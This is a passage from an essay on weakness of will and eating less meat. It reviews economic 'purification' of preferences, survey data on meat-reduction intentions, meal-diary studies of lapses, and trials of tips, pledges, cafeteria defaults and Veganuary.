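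Hausman lists akrasia among the flaws that can distort preferences, along with inattention and addiction. If Dana ordered the burger against her judgment, a purifier could therefore treat the order as an error and infer that she preferred the beans.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has probably misread it. Mistakes about food are harder to identify. Their paper describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The time of day when someone chooses seems a poor reason to prefer a Mars bar to an apple, but we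 can't infer from this which was the right choice.

To test whether better reasoning would give an answer, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he will feel inclined towards whichever is at the front, as Joe does, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. So removing Joe's mistakes may not reveal a hidden preference.

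Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on a picture of an "inner rational agent", with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this agent's mind works. Infante and colleagues doubt that it can be identified with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, as some economists might suggest. They argue that reflective thinking probably evolved to help older, automatic processes, and that there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

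Their objection is weaker in Dana's case than in Joe's. Joe has no view about whether cake is better than fruit, whereas Dana concluded in January that she should eat less meat. If SuperReasoner had reached that conclusion about a particular meal, his self-control would have let him act on it. But if Dana's plan always allowed for the occasional Friday burger, a purifier has no judgment about that dinner to recover and would have to invent one.

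*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later paper, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality from structural rationality, which is usually understood as whether a person's attitudes fit together. It argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner agent. This may answer the psychological objection. But consistency alone doesn't favour Dana losing her taste for burgers over giving up her plan, since either change would make her attitudes fit together better.

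Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist may tidy up someone's inconsistent choices to use them in a model, as long as he doesn't claim to have found what the person really wanted. An AI could treat Dana's wishes the same way, but it would still need a reason to tidy them in one direction rather than the other.

### Deciding without a ranking

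If neither Dana's craving nor her wish to be rid of it automatically takes priority, somebody still has to decide what she eats. The simplest method is to follow the stronger desire. If the stronger desire is whichever one moves her to act, it is the craving, because she ordered the burger. This is the same as the economist's method of reading her values from her choices. If strength means how strongly each thing attracts her, the answer may depend on when we ask, as it did with the snacks.

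Another method is to follow whichever desire is better. Most readers side with Huck's sympathy against his conscience because they think the sympathy is better. But someone has to make that judgment, and the experiments suggest that people who do so easily mistake their own opinion for a fact about the other person.

Dana could judge for herself which desire to act on. This seems right in most cases, but it gives her judgment authority over her cravings, so one does outrank the other. It also gives Ray's judgment authority over his pity. Bennett would want Ray to check his principles against his sympathies before deciding, and an AI could encourage that, but Ray might do it carefully and still want to hunt.

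Dana may be able to avoid a final decision by eating meat at some meals and not at others. She eats about a thousand meals a year, and a plan to eat less meat leaves room for some burgers. She would still have to decide how many, but she could try a number and change it. This wouldn't help Ray much. He could shoot a deer in some years and not in others, but if he asks an AI to help him stop pitying deer, it has to either help him or refuse.

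## How many people intend to eat less meat, and how often they fail

Polls find that between a fifth and two-thirds of people want to eat less meat. Much of the variation comes from how much commitment a yes implies.

### From being open to it to intending it

People agree most readily that they are open to eating less meat. In August 2025 the Food Foundation and Eating Better, an alliance of British organisations that want people to eat less and better meat, commissioned a poll of 1,733 UK adults. According to Eating Better's *Public attitudes survey 2025* (2025), 66% were open to eating less meat, up from 61% a year earlier. The 66% is made up of 39% who said yes and 27% who said maybe.

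Most respondents thought that fewer than 40% of the population were open to cutting down on meat. Eating Better treats this as a misconception, but the estimate was about right if respondents took the question to mean people who would give a definite yes.

American figures show a similar gap between willingness and action. A Harris Poll found that 62% were willing to eat less meat (*62% of Americans Willing to Reduce Meat Consumption*, on the food news site Green Queen). In another survey, only about a quarter were limiting it (*A Quarter of Americans Are Limiting Meat*, also on Green Queen).

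In ten European countries, 51% of meat eaters said they were already cutting their annual intake, up from 46% in 2021, according to University of Copenhagen's *Most Europeans are reducing their meat consumption, EU-funded survey finds* (2023). ProVeg, an organisation that promotes plant-based food, carried out the survey of 7,500 people. Over the same period, the share of people who identified as flexitarian fell from 30% to 27%. ProVeg defined a flexitarian as someone who sometimes eats meat, is trying to eat less of it and often chooses plant-based food instead. Many people who say they are cutting down apparently don't claim to choose plant-based food often. The polling company YouGov has a stricter definition, quoted by Our World in Data, that includes only people who are mainly vegetarian and occasionally eat meat or fish.

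The longest American series of surveys comes from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. In its first survey, in 2017, 54.0% of the people who gave an opinion agreed with the statement "I am currently trying to consume fewer animal-based foods", which also mentioned eating more plant-based foods. More of them (66.9%) agreed that people in general should do this. The institute has repeated the survey five times, and *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) contains the answers of all 7,165 participants. The statement is easy to agree with because it covers milk and eggs as well as meat and has no deadline. Someone who has mainly been eating more fruit might well say yes.

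A single Canadian poll shows the effect of wording. Humane World for Animals, the charity that also commissioned the Harris Poll, reports that 54% of Canadians are interested in eating more plant-based food or are working on it. That figure combines the 24% who are actively trying with the 30% who are interested.

Richter, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing meat consumption* that 49% of the German population intend to limit their meat in future, based on a 2022 telephone survey of 3,178 adults. That includes 14% who already never eat meat, 30% who sometimes skip it and want to do so more often, and 5% who haven't started skipping it but want to. The last two groups are in Dana's position, and together they make up about 41% of Germans who eat meat.

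The same adjustment weakens another finding by Richter and colleagues, that 55% of people who rarely or never eat a lot of meat intended to limit it in future, compared with 39% of frequent meat eaters. If we leave out the people who never eat meat, the first figure falls to roughly 43%, so light and heavy meat eaters are about equally likely to intend to limit it.

Laffan, Lades and Delaney (2023), in *Paths that lead astray*, set a deadline. In October 2021 they asked a representative sample of 1,492 UK residents whether they intended to eat less meat in the coming four weeks. They counted only "definitely yes" and "probably yes", which gave 20.3% of the 1,395 meat eaters. (Elsewhere they give 21.5%, which matches a breakdown by sex that covers 1,296 people. Either way, it is about one in five.)

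Çoker and van der Linden used the same four-week period in a 2020 study, which Laffan and colleagues cite. Just under 34% of their representative British sample said they were at least somewhat likely to cut down on meat. People can think they are somewhat likely to do something without having decided to do it, and a resolution in Holton's sense requires a decision.

| Question | Where and when | Who counts | Result |
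|---|---|---|---|
| Open to eating less meat ("yes" or "maybe") | UK, 2025 | Adults | 66% |
| The same question, "yes" only | UK, 2025 | Adults | 39% |
| Trying to eat fewer animal foods and more plants | US, 2017 | Adults with an opinion | 54% |
| Cutting annual meat intake | Ten European countries, 2023 | Meat eaters | 51% |
| Intends to eat less meat in future | Germany, 2022 | Meat eaters | 41% |
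| At least somewhat likely to eat less within four weeks | UK, 2020 | Adults | 34% |
| Definitely or probably intends to within four weeks | UK, 2021 | Meat eaters | 20% |

These surveys were done in different countries and years, so wording can't explain all of the differences. The two British four-week figures are the closest to a fair comparison, but a slightly softer question seems to have raised one of them by more than ten percentage points. Several sponsors want people to eat less meat, and respondents may have guessed which answer sounded better.

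The share of people who say they have cut down is near the bottom of this range. In the Eating Better poll, 22% said they were eating less meat than a year earlier and 10% said they were eating more. Richter and colleagues note that yearly meat consumption per person in Germany fell from 60.9 kg in 2012 to 52 kg in 2022. The 2022 figure is still more than three times the roughly 15 kg that German dietary guidelines allow.

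### Nobody asks about second-order desires

The American survey covers a judgment (people should eat fewer animal foods) and an effort (I am trying to), and Laffan and colleagues asked about an intention. None of these questions is about whether people wish they wanted meat less, as Dana does when she wishes burgers didn't appeal to her, so we can't tell from these surveys how common that wish is.

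Some survey questions come fairly close to measuring which tastes people would like to have. The American series also includes a question on whether people would prefer to eat more plant-based foods and fewer conventional ones if they cost the same, according to Our World in Data's *Dietary choices and meat-eating* (2026), but this concerns what they would choose if prices were different. In the Eating Better poll, 44% said they would like to eat more beans. Some of them may wish they liked beans more, but 60% of respondents already enjoy eating them, so others probably just want more of something they like.

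The German survey has some indirect evidence. Of the people who only occasionally avoid meat, 9% said they did so because they disliked the taste, compared with 32% of those who never eat it. So most people who are cutting down probably still like meat, as Dana does. But 57% of the occasional avoiders said they did so partly because they like vegetarian food, and someone who enjoys both has less reason to wish her tastes were different.

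A pollster could easily ask people, "Do you wish you enjoyed meat less?" To identify what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, she would also have to ask which desire they want to act on when they crave meat but have planned to eat something else.

### What meat reducers ate

Çoker and van der Linden pointed out that research on meat tended to measure people's intentions and their eating at the same time. Laffan and colleagues measured intentions first, recruiting people who had said they intended to eat less meat. On up to two later days, participants wrote short notes about the previous day's breakfast, lunch and dinner, then used them to answer questions about each meal. The notes help people remember particular meals instead of reporting what they usually eat.

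In all, 633 meat reducers described 2,777 meals.

| | Share of all meals | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted meat | 33.1% | 920 |
| Ate meat | 26.9% | 748 |
| Ate meat and regretted it | 12.5% | 347 |

(An appendix puts wanting meat at 35.3%. "Wanting" could mean anything from thinking that some meat would be nice to having a strong craving.)

The 12.5% is a share of all meals, and nearly a third of those were breakfasts, when people seldom ate meat. Counting only meals with meat, the share is 46%. At these averages, someone who eats three meals a day would eat meat five or six times a week and regret it two or three times.

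Participants wanted meat at about 170 more meals than they ate it, so there were at least that many meals when they wanted meat but didn't eat it. This could be self-control, or there may have been no meat in the house.

We can't tell from these figures how many of the 633 people failed, because Laffan and colleagues didn't ask how much people meant to cut down and had no comparison group of people who didn't intend to. McIntosh, Griffiths and colleagues (2026), in *From intention–behavior gap to dietary affordances*, mention research in which consumers were willing to eat around 20% less meat. A man who used to eat meat every day and cut down by a fifth would still eat it five or six times a week, so he could eat as much meat as the average participant and have done what he intended.

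Of the people in the representative sample who intended to eat less meat, 90% meant to cut down on red meat, 60% on pork and 41% on poultry. But Laffan and colleagues counted poultry as meat when they recorded meals, so a chicken sandwich counts as eating meat even for someone who planned to give up only beef. Many people seem to be replacing red meat with poultry. In the Eating Better poll, 30% had cut down on lamb over the past year, while 26% were eating more fresh chicken. Green Queen reports that Americans who limit meat are cutting back only on red meat, and that 86% of them eat poultry at least weekly.

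### Regret as a sign of a lapse

Laffan and colleagues asked about regret because someone who intends to eat less meat in general may not intend to avoid it at a particular meal. In their example, someone plans to cut down over the coming weeks but never meant to change Sunday dinner with the family. Eating the roast is then an exception she had always allowed for, which was also one of the innocent explanations of Dana's burger. People often feel regret when they fail to do what they intended, so the researchers treated eating meat and regretting it as the closest of their three measures to a lapse.

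Participants rated their regret on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and any answer above "not at all" counted as regret. The 46% therefore includes people who felt only slight regret as well as people who felt a lot.

Counting regretted meals will miss some lapses. If Dana persuades herself at the counter that she has earned a burger, and still thinks so on Saturday, she has given up her resolution without regretting it. It will also include some meals that weren't lapses, since a man might regret a kebab because it gave him a stomach ache. Laffan and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have felt regret only because the survey made them think about the meal, or reported it to seem like they cared.

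We also can't tell from next-day regret whether someone acted against her judgment at dinner or whether temptation had already changed her judgment, which Holton thinks is typical. To find akrasia in the strict sense, researchers would have to ask people, as they order, what they think it would be best to eat.

Asking people in advance which meals they intend to change would be more exact. Laffan and colleagues considered this, but asking for such specific plans resembles the planning exercises that researchers use to help people keep their intentions, so the question itself might change what participants ate.

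### Reasons for cutting down

In the representative sample, 73% of those who intended to cut down gave health as a reason, 63% the environment, 52% animal welfare and 27% expense. Hardly anyone gave religion or politics. People could choose several reasons, and on average chose more than two.

About half of these people could therefore have what Aaltola calls omnivore's akrasia, which requires a belief that it is wrong to harm animals for pleasure. The actual share is probably smaller, because someone can care about animal welfare without thinking that eating meat is indefensible.

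Health also came first in the German survey, where 87% of people who at least occasionally avoid meat mentioned it, and in ProVeg's, at 47%. In the Eating Better poll, only 19% listed it as a possible motivator, behind how animals are reared (36%), saving money (31%) and where the meat comes from (30%). This may be partly because the poll also covered people with no plans to cut down. Slightly more of its meat eaters thought eating less meat would harm their health than thought it would help.

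Laffan and colleagues compared people who gave each reason with those who didn't. They reported the differences using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Reason for cutting down | Wanting meat | Eating meat | Eating meat and regretting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Odds 33% higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Animal welfare | Odds 21% lower | No clear difference | Odds 59% higher |
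| Environment | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People who cared about animal welfare wanted meat at fewer meals than other reducers, but there was no clear sign that they ate less of it. They were more likely to regret eating it, as we would expect if they thought eating meat was wrong and not merely unhealthy. These results fit Aaltola's picture fairly well, but they could also arise if people with moral reasons ate meat mostly when somebody else had cooked it, or if they felt more pressure to say they regretted it.

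People with health reasons for eating less meat wanted it more often. Perhaps those who love meat are more likely to eat enough of it to worry about their health. People can also cut down for their health without finding meat any less appealing.

Together, the three reasons accounted for about 1% of the variation in wanting and regretting meat, and even less of the variation in eating it, so they wouldn't help much in predicting what a particular person will do. A person's reasons may still matter for how an AI should interpret a lapse.

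### Where people lapse

Who people ate with and what meal they were eating mattered far more than their reasons. The table compares the odds in each situation with the odds in the situation in brackets.

| Situation | Wanting meat | Eating meat | Eating meat and regretting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others are eating meat (they aren't) | 18.7 times | 14.1 times | 7.5 times |
| Dinner (breakfast) | 10.4 times | 13.4 times | 10.1 times |
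| Café or restaurant (home) | 3.8 times | 3.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Friend's or relative's home (own home) | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | No clear difference |
| Somebody else chose the food (the reducer had a say) | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 3.0 times |

Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is, but the difference here is still very large. If a woman has a 10% chance of eating meat when nobody around her is eating it, multiplying her odds by 14.1 raises the chance to about 61%.

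Other people's influence may not explain all of this, though. A couple who share one dinner will either both eat meat or both go without, and people who want a steak may arrange to meet friends at a steakhouse. Laffan and colleagues say that they found associations, not causes. They did find that eating with a partner, friends or relatives was no longer associated with eating more meat once they accounted for whether the companions were eating it.

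Dana's Friday dinner with colleagues combines several of these risks, although Fridays were no worse than Mondays. Sunday was the only day when people were clearly more likely to eat meat than on Monday. They were also more likely to eat meat at meals they described as unusual.

Restaurants are risky, but reducers' meals in cafés and restaurants made up only 164 of the 2,777 meals in the study. Even if reducers had eaten meat and regretted it at all 164, more than half of the meat meals they regretted would have happened elsewhere. Most meals in the study were at home, where people usually have more control over what food is available.

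Reducers ate more meat in restaurants and in other people's homes than in their own, but they were clearly more likely to regret it only in restaurants. Laffan and colleagues suggest this may be because people's intentions apply less to meals with family and friends. If so, the stew at Dana's grandmother's house was not something Dana had planned to avoid. However, the study covered only 95 meals at friends' and relatives' homes, so it could easily have missed a real difference in regret.

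Some of these situations probably predict meat eating among people in general. An earlier study of a representative British sample also found more meat eating on Sundays and away from home. A reducer who eats a Sunday roast may be doing what people around her do on Sundays, whether or not they have resolved to eat less meat.

### The claim that people carry out half their intentions

Psychologists often estimate that people carry out about half of what they intend to do. Much of the evidence concerns exercise. *There remains a significant intention behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and put the gap between intending to exercise and doing it at 47.6%. Very few people who didn't intend to exercise did so, so intentions do make a difference.

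This is close to the 46% of meat meals that reducers regretted, but the exercise figure is about people who fail to do what they intended, while the meat figure is about meals and leaves out those at which reducers ate something else. Reducers ate meat they regretted at only one in eight of all their meals.

Exercise is also easier to score than eating less meat, because "eat less meat" doesn't specify how much less is enough. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), an earlier meta-analysis, used public health guidelines to judge whether a person had exercised enough.

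Other studies measure how well intentions predict behaviour. One meta-analysis of environmentally friendly behaviour, cited by Laffan and colleagues, found that intentions accounted for 27% of the variation in what people did. This figure measures how well differences in intention predict differences in behaviour, not how many people did what they intended. If everybody intended equally strongly to recycle and half of them did, intentions would explain none of the variation, because they would be the same for everyone.

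*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened some participants' intentions but not others'. According to *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, a medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, of 0.36 standard deviations. Persuading more people to want to eat less meat would probably reduce how much meat they eat, but by less than their survey answers would suggest.

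### Weak will, missing options and vague plans

We can use the meal diaries to estimate roughly how much of reducers' meat-eating could be due to weakness of will. Reducers ate meat at about 748 meals and had no regrets about 401 of them. Many of those 401 were probably exceptions they had allowed for, or chicken eaten by people who were only giving up beef. A plan to eat "less" is also so vague that people can easily eat meat without breaking the plan. But some of the 401 must have been lapses that people had talked themselves into.

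That leaves 347 regretted meals. If the odds in the table hold for the whole sample, somebody else chose the food at about a fifth of these. The other 280 or so are a little under two-fifths of all the meat meals and about a tenth of all the meals the reducers ate. They are the most likely cases of weakness of will, at least in Holton's sense.

Even some of those people may have had little real choice. A woman who picks a restaurant with her friends has helped to choose the food, but the only meatless main course there may be a plate of chips. Participants who said that cost mattered more to their choice were also more likely to eat meat and regret it, which suggests that meat was sometimes the cheaper option.

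McIntosh and colleagues think lack of opportunity explains much of the gap between intention and behaviour. They note that attitudes, social norms and people's sense of control over what they do together explain only about 20–30% of the variation in behaviour. They argue that people often fail to eat sustainably because sustainable meals are harder to get, more expensive or more likely to go wrong, and that researchers have been too quick to blame weak self-control.

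They offer a simple model of how someone chooses among the meals available to her. Each meal gets a weight:

**weight = H × exp(γ × (V + P))**

V is how well the meal fits what she wants, including taste and price. P is how reliably she can carry it out, H is the strength of her habit of choosing it, and γ is how strongly she favours the option with the better score. Her chance of choosing a meal is that meal's weight divided by the total weight of all the meals she could have.

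Suppose Dana is choosing between her usual beef dinner and a new bean dish, γ is 1, and V + P is 3 for both. If her habit strength is 3 for beef and 1 for the bean dish, she will choose beef 75% of the time, even though the two meals score the same. If she then finds a bean recipe that never fails, and its P rises by 1, her chance of choosing beans goes from 25% to about 48%.

McIntosh and colleagues conclude that governments and food companies should change what is on offer instead of trying to motivate people. But in their formula, making Dana want the beans more has the same effect as making them more reliable, if V rises by the same amount. Their conclusion depends on P being easier to raise than V, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the model.

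Their model also can't represent akrasia. V covers everything that attracts Dana to a meal, so her craving for beef and her judgment that beans would be better both go into the scores. The formula can't record that she thinks one of them should decide what she orders. Ordering beef against her judgment would therefore look the same as ordering it because she thought it was best.

The diaries contain some evidence of temptation. Reducers were more likely to want meat, eat it and regret it when craving mattered more to their choice. A shortage of meatless food wouldn't explain this by itself. But a craving is easier to resist when there is something else good to eat, so a lack of willpower and a lack of options can both contribute to the same meal. Researchers can learn more about willpower's role by helping some reducers keep their resolutions and comparing what they eat with what other reducers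 eat.

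## What happens when people get help to keep their resolution

Suppose a friend offers to help Dana eat less meat. The friend could text her on Friday mornings, help her choose restaurants, or hold $50 of her money and give it away if she orders beef. How Dana responds to the offer should depend on which explanation of why she ate the burger is right.

If Dana orders burgers out of weakness of will, we would expect her to welcome help, eat less meat when she gets it, and be glad afterwards. If she didn't mean it when she said she wanted to eat less meat, she should turn the help down, or accept it politely and gradually return to her old habits. On the economist's more generous reading, Dana sincerely wants to eat less meat but won't put up with duller dinners, so she should cut down while somebody makes it easy, enjoy her meals a bit less, and stop when the help stops. If McIntosh and colleagues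 are right that people mostly lack good meatless options, a better menu should have a large effect, while advice about temptation should have little.

Researchers have now run several trials that bear on these predictions, although they didn't design any of them to compare the four.

### Tips for dealing with temptation

The most direct test comes from Seffen, König and Dohle (2026), in *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*. They recruited German students who ate meat at least four times a week and were willing to cut down, and analysed the results for 156 of them. For a week the students ate as usual and recorded each evening how much meat they had eaten. For the next three weeks the researchers asked all of them to eat less meat, and sent each of them a message every morning. The students' messages depended on which of four groups they had landed in at random:

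- The control group got only a reminder to fill in the diary.
- A second group got tips for the moment of temptation, such as concentrating on the vegetarian dishes, thinking about the harm meat does, or using willpower.
- A third group got tips for avoiding temptation, such as choosing a restaurant with plenty of appealing vegetarian food.
- The last group got both kinds of tip, on alternate days.

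A month after the messages stopped, the students kept the diary for one more week.

The process model, a leading theory of self-control, predicts that avoiding temptation works better than resisting it, because people who avoid it never have to fight the craving. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner avoids temptation by booking the vegetarian restaurant in the morning.

Across all four groups, the share of main meals without meat rose from 59% to 72%. When students did eat meat, the average portion shrank from about 112 g to 99 g. Compared with the control group, students who got tips raised their odds of a meat-free meal by a further 27%, and getting both kinds of tip worked better than getting one. But the tips didn't clearly reduce the total amount of meat they ate.

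| Group | Change in meat per main meal during the three weeks | Change a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of tip | −20.8 g | −24.2 g |
| Tips for avoiding temptation | −18.7 g | −21.1 g |
| Tips for the moment of temptation | −14.3 g | −14.5 g |
| No tips | −16.7 g | −20.2 g |

The differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Students rated the tips for avoiding temptation as more helpful than the others (4.2 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale), but those tips didn't work reliably better, so the trial doesn't support the process model. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since it had fewer than the 252 people the researchers had hoped to recruit.

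At the follow-up, 132 students still filled in their diaries, and about 74% of their main meals had no meat. Students who had received tips were no longer clearly ahead of the control group, even in the number of meat-free meals.

The students also became more satisfied with their diets. Their average rating started at about 4 on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.6 points during the three weeks, and was 0.7 points above the starting average by the follow-up. Someone who ate meat because she preferred it, all things considered, should have become less satisfied. The researchers asked only one question about satisfaction, and some students may have been pleased with themselves more than with the food. But a person who had kept a resolution would be pleased with herself, so even that would fit the weakness-of-will account better than the economist's.

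### Why the students without tips cut down too

The control group also got help. The researchers asked these students about their motives, told them to eat less meat, and paid them to write down every evening what they had eaten. Seffen and colleagues give much of the credit to the diary, because people who monitor what they do can compare it with what they meant to do. They add that stating an intention can prompt people to act on it, and that some students may have found their own strategies. Every student kept a diary, so the trial can't separate these causes.

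A diary gives Dana no new argument against beef, and the restaurant still serves the same food. If keeping one is enough to make her eat less meat, many of her earlier meals probably reflected inattention more than a settled preference. This is close to Descartes' account of drifting attention. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that meat eaters have cravings they can barely resist, since a questionnaire at seven in the evening would do little to curb such cravings.

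However, the students knew what the researchers wanted, and nobody checked what they ate. A student who ate a sausage and left it out of her diary would look the same in the results as one who didn't eat it.

Marty, Biehlmann and colleagues (2025) ran a French trial, reported in *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, with 366 students who wanted to spend a month eating less meat. They randomly assigned about half to do it in February and the rest to wait until June. Each student chose a target of eating meat six times a week, three times a week or not at all. The February group got recipes, weekly emails and daily Instagram posts.

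| | Change in daily meat during February | Change in daily meat by May |
|---|---|---|
| February group | −67 g | −50 g |
| Waiting group | −33 g | −47 g |

By May the two groups no longer differed, though the February group had kept about three-quarters of its reduction. The gap closed partly because the February students had slipped back a little, and almost as much because the waiting students had cut down further before anyone sent them a recipe. Marty and colleagues suspect that signing up was enough to get the waiting students started.

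Some of the reported change may not be real. By May both groups reported eating roughly 400 fewer calories a day than in January, about a fifth of their intake. Giving up 50 g of meat would explain only a small part of that. Some students may have grown tired of the 109-food questionnaire and left foods out. Nearly a third of the students had dropped out.

### Plans for particular obstacles

If people who say they want to eat less meat don't mean it, those who say it most firmly should cut down no more than anyone else. Loy, Wieber and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Sustainable Food Consumption*, collected data that can test this. They advertised for meat eaters in general, so some participants firmly intended to cut down and others hardly intended to at all. Sixty people joined and 55 finished, most of them students.

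After a week of keeping a diary, participants rated how strongly they intended to eat less meat. They all read a text about the effects of meat on the environment, health and animals. About half then also did a written exercise:

1. They chose a goal, such as one vegetarian day a week.
2. They imagined the best thing that would come of reaching it.
3. They picked out the two main obstacles in their way.
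4. They wrote two if-then plans for each obstacle, one to prevent it and one to overcome it. A person who always wants meat after sport might plan to cook half the usual amount, with more vegetables.

Among people who did the exercise, those with stronger intentions cut down more. The correlation between intention and reduction was 0.54 in the first week and 0.53 in the fourth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among people who only read the text, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.14, neither clearly different from zero.

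People stated their intentions before the exercise, so their statements already contained information about what they would do with a plan. An economist who watched only the people without plans would have concluded that the statements were worthless. The exercise made no clear difference to people with weak intentions, so it didn't create a wish to cut down where there was none.

The trial was small, with 27 people in one group and 28 in the other. By chance, those who made plans started out eating more meat (109 g a day against 87 g), and by the end both groups were eating just under 60 g a day. When Loy and colleagues compared only people with similar starting levels, the difference between the groups in how well intentions predicted behaviour was still clear in the first week but not in the fourth.

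### A promise that runs out

In *Monitoring a meat-free pledge with smartphones* (Piazza, Gregson and colleagues, 2021), 325 meat eaters in Britain, Germany and Australia recorded what they ate for 28 days and sent in a photograph of their main meal. The researchers randomly chose which of them to invite to go without meat. They asked the pledgers to "do their best" and promised that nobody would lose money for failing.

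Only three people declined, which is consistent with the weakness-of-will account's prediction that people will eagerly welcome help. But we can infer little about what the participants value from their agreement, because the researchers hadn't looked for people who wanted to cut down and paid participants about £30 each. People will apparently agree to a month without meat when a researcher asks them nicely and there is no penalty for failing.

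Pledgers ate less meat than the control group in all three countries. The estimates imply a cut of more than three-quarters in Germany, nearly half in Australia and about a quarter in Britain. The Germans had a head start, because 43% already limited their meat. Even so, the average pledger recorded eating meat about 14 times in the month they had pledged to eat none. Pledgers who began with more motivation and confidence ate much less meat (the correlation was −0.59). So intentions can predict behaviour without if-then plans, at least when everyone has agreed to the same definite goal.

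Pledgers craved meat more than the control group did, although the researchers had expected them to crave it less as they filled up on other food. Their average craving was still low, about halfway between "no cravings" and "some cravings". For someone with Dana's second-order desire, a month without burgers could bring the conduct she wants but leave her wanting burgers more than before. By David George's test, her tastes would have changed for the worse, at least for that month.

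One month after the pledge ended, the pledgers were eating as much meat as they had at the start. Piazza and colleagues measured this by asking about a single day, which is a rough guide to anyone's diet. The return to meat also shouldn't be called a failure of will, because the pledge was for 28 days and eating meat afterwards didn't break it.

### Taking meat off display

These trials didn't change the food on offer, but Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging*, studied a Dutch university cafeteria that began displaying almost only vegetarian food. Customers could still buy meat at about the same price, but they had to find it on a screen above the counter and ask for it. The researchers counted lunchtime sales over three two-week periods.

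| | Vegetarian items sold | Meat items sold | Meat as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before the change | 641 | 604 | 49% |
| Just after it | 1,325 | 168 | 11% |
| Ten weeks later | 1,283 | 78 | 6% |

This is a far bigger change than any of the tips produced. But the researchers had no second cafeteria for comparison, and the managers also began to stock fewer meat dishes and more vegetarian ones. The range on offer can itself affect what people choose. *The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales* describes a trial in six English workplace cafeterias, which replaced one meat dish with a vegetarian one over seven weeks. Customers became 41% more likely to choose a vegetarian meal. Both results support McIntosh and colleagues' view that people eat what is easy to get.

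The Dutch researchers also surveyed 227 regular customers and found no sign that the change made people angrier or more likely to feel that the cafeteria was threatening their freedom. They didn't know what these customers had bought, so the survey may have missed the most irritated meat eaters.

One part of the survey comes close to measuring akrasia. Customers rated how far they agreed, for example, that it would be better for them to eat more vegetarian meals but that they didn't manage it. Their average score hardly changed even though the cafeteria had changed what people ate for lunch, perhaps because they were thinking of dinner when they answered.

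Aaltola expected nudges to work best on people who already hold the relevant value, but in an earlier experiment that Ardesch and colleagues describe, a vegetarian default raised vegetarian choices more among people who didn't intend to eat less meat than among people who did. Perhaps the second group would have chosen the vegetarian dish anyway. A change in sales after a nudge shows that many customers didn't want meat enough to ask for it, but not that they had been weak-willed. Someone with no wish to cut down will also take the vegetarian default if he doesn't care much either way.

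### Veganuary and former vegetarians

Most people who try to change their diets do it without a researcher paying them. Veganuary, a campaign that asks people to eat vegan food in January, surveys its participants six months later. In Veganuary (2025), 32% said they were still fully vegan and 80% said they had at least halved the animal products they ate. Veganuary (2024) reported that 81% had at least halved them and only 3% had cut nothing. The share who had at least halved them was over 82% in 2026, according to La Zona Veggie's *Más del 82% de los participantes en Veganuary* (2026).

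However, Veganuary sent the 2025 survey to 237,346 people and got 2,115 replies, fewer than one in a hundred. People who are still eating vegan food have more reason to answer than people who gave up early. If everyone who didn't reply had returned to their old diet, the share who had at least halved their animal products would be about 0.7%, rather than the 80% found among those who replied. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from this survey.

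Sales figures offer a partial check. *Do promotions of healthier or more sustainable foods increase sales?* looked at British supermarkets that promoted plant-based food for Veganuary in 2021. Each store sold about 60 more of the promoted items a week, but meat sales showed no clear change. Most shoppers weren't taking part in Veganuary, so those who were could have bought much less meat without clearly changing total sales.

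A better study, by Piazza and colleagues, followed 1,539 people in seven British campaigns for a year. At each of six checks, just over half said they were meeting their goals. But 82% of them had already been cutting down when they joined, and the most successful had already given up most animal products.

The figures are worse for people who give up meat completely. *Autonomous motivation, goal-facilitating behaviours, and dietary goal progress* cites research showing that the United States has more than five times as many former vegetarians and vegans as current ones, which implies that over 80% abandon the diet. That count includes anybody who ever tried, even if they gave up meat for only a few weeks decades ago. It wouldn't include Dana, because she only wants to eat less meat.

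People can also fall short without feeling that they have failed. *Going Vegan Or Vegetarian*, a study by Faunalytics, a research organisation that supports animal advocates, tracked people for six months as they changed their diets. At the end, 88% felt successful, though only 28% felt completely successful. On average, participants were eating 6.1 more servings of animal products a month than they had intended. Many of them seem to have treated their target as something to get close to, although a strict observer would count several broken resolutions a month.

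### Nobody has offered meat reducers a binding commitment

Dana could ignore a morning tip, and people could break Piazza and colleagues' pledge without penalty. The $50 deposit, by contrast, is a commitment device, a step she takes now that raises the penalty for a later lapse. *Reducing the Consumer Attitude–Behaviour Gap in Animal Welfare*, a review of nudges, suggests that such commitments suit people who already want to change and work best when the penalty for failure is high.

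A deposit would also be a better test than a free tip. Dana has a reason to hand over the money if she expects to be tempted and wants to stick to her plan, but not if she just likes the idea of eating less meat.

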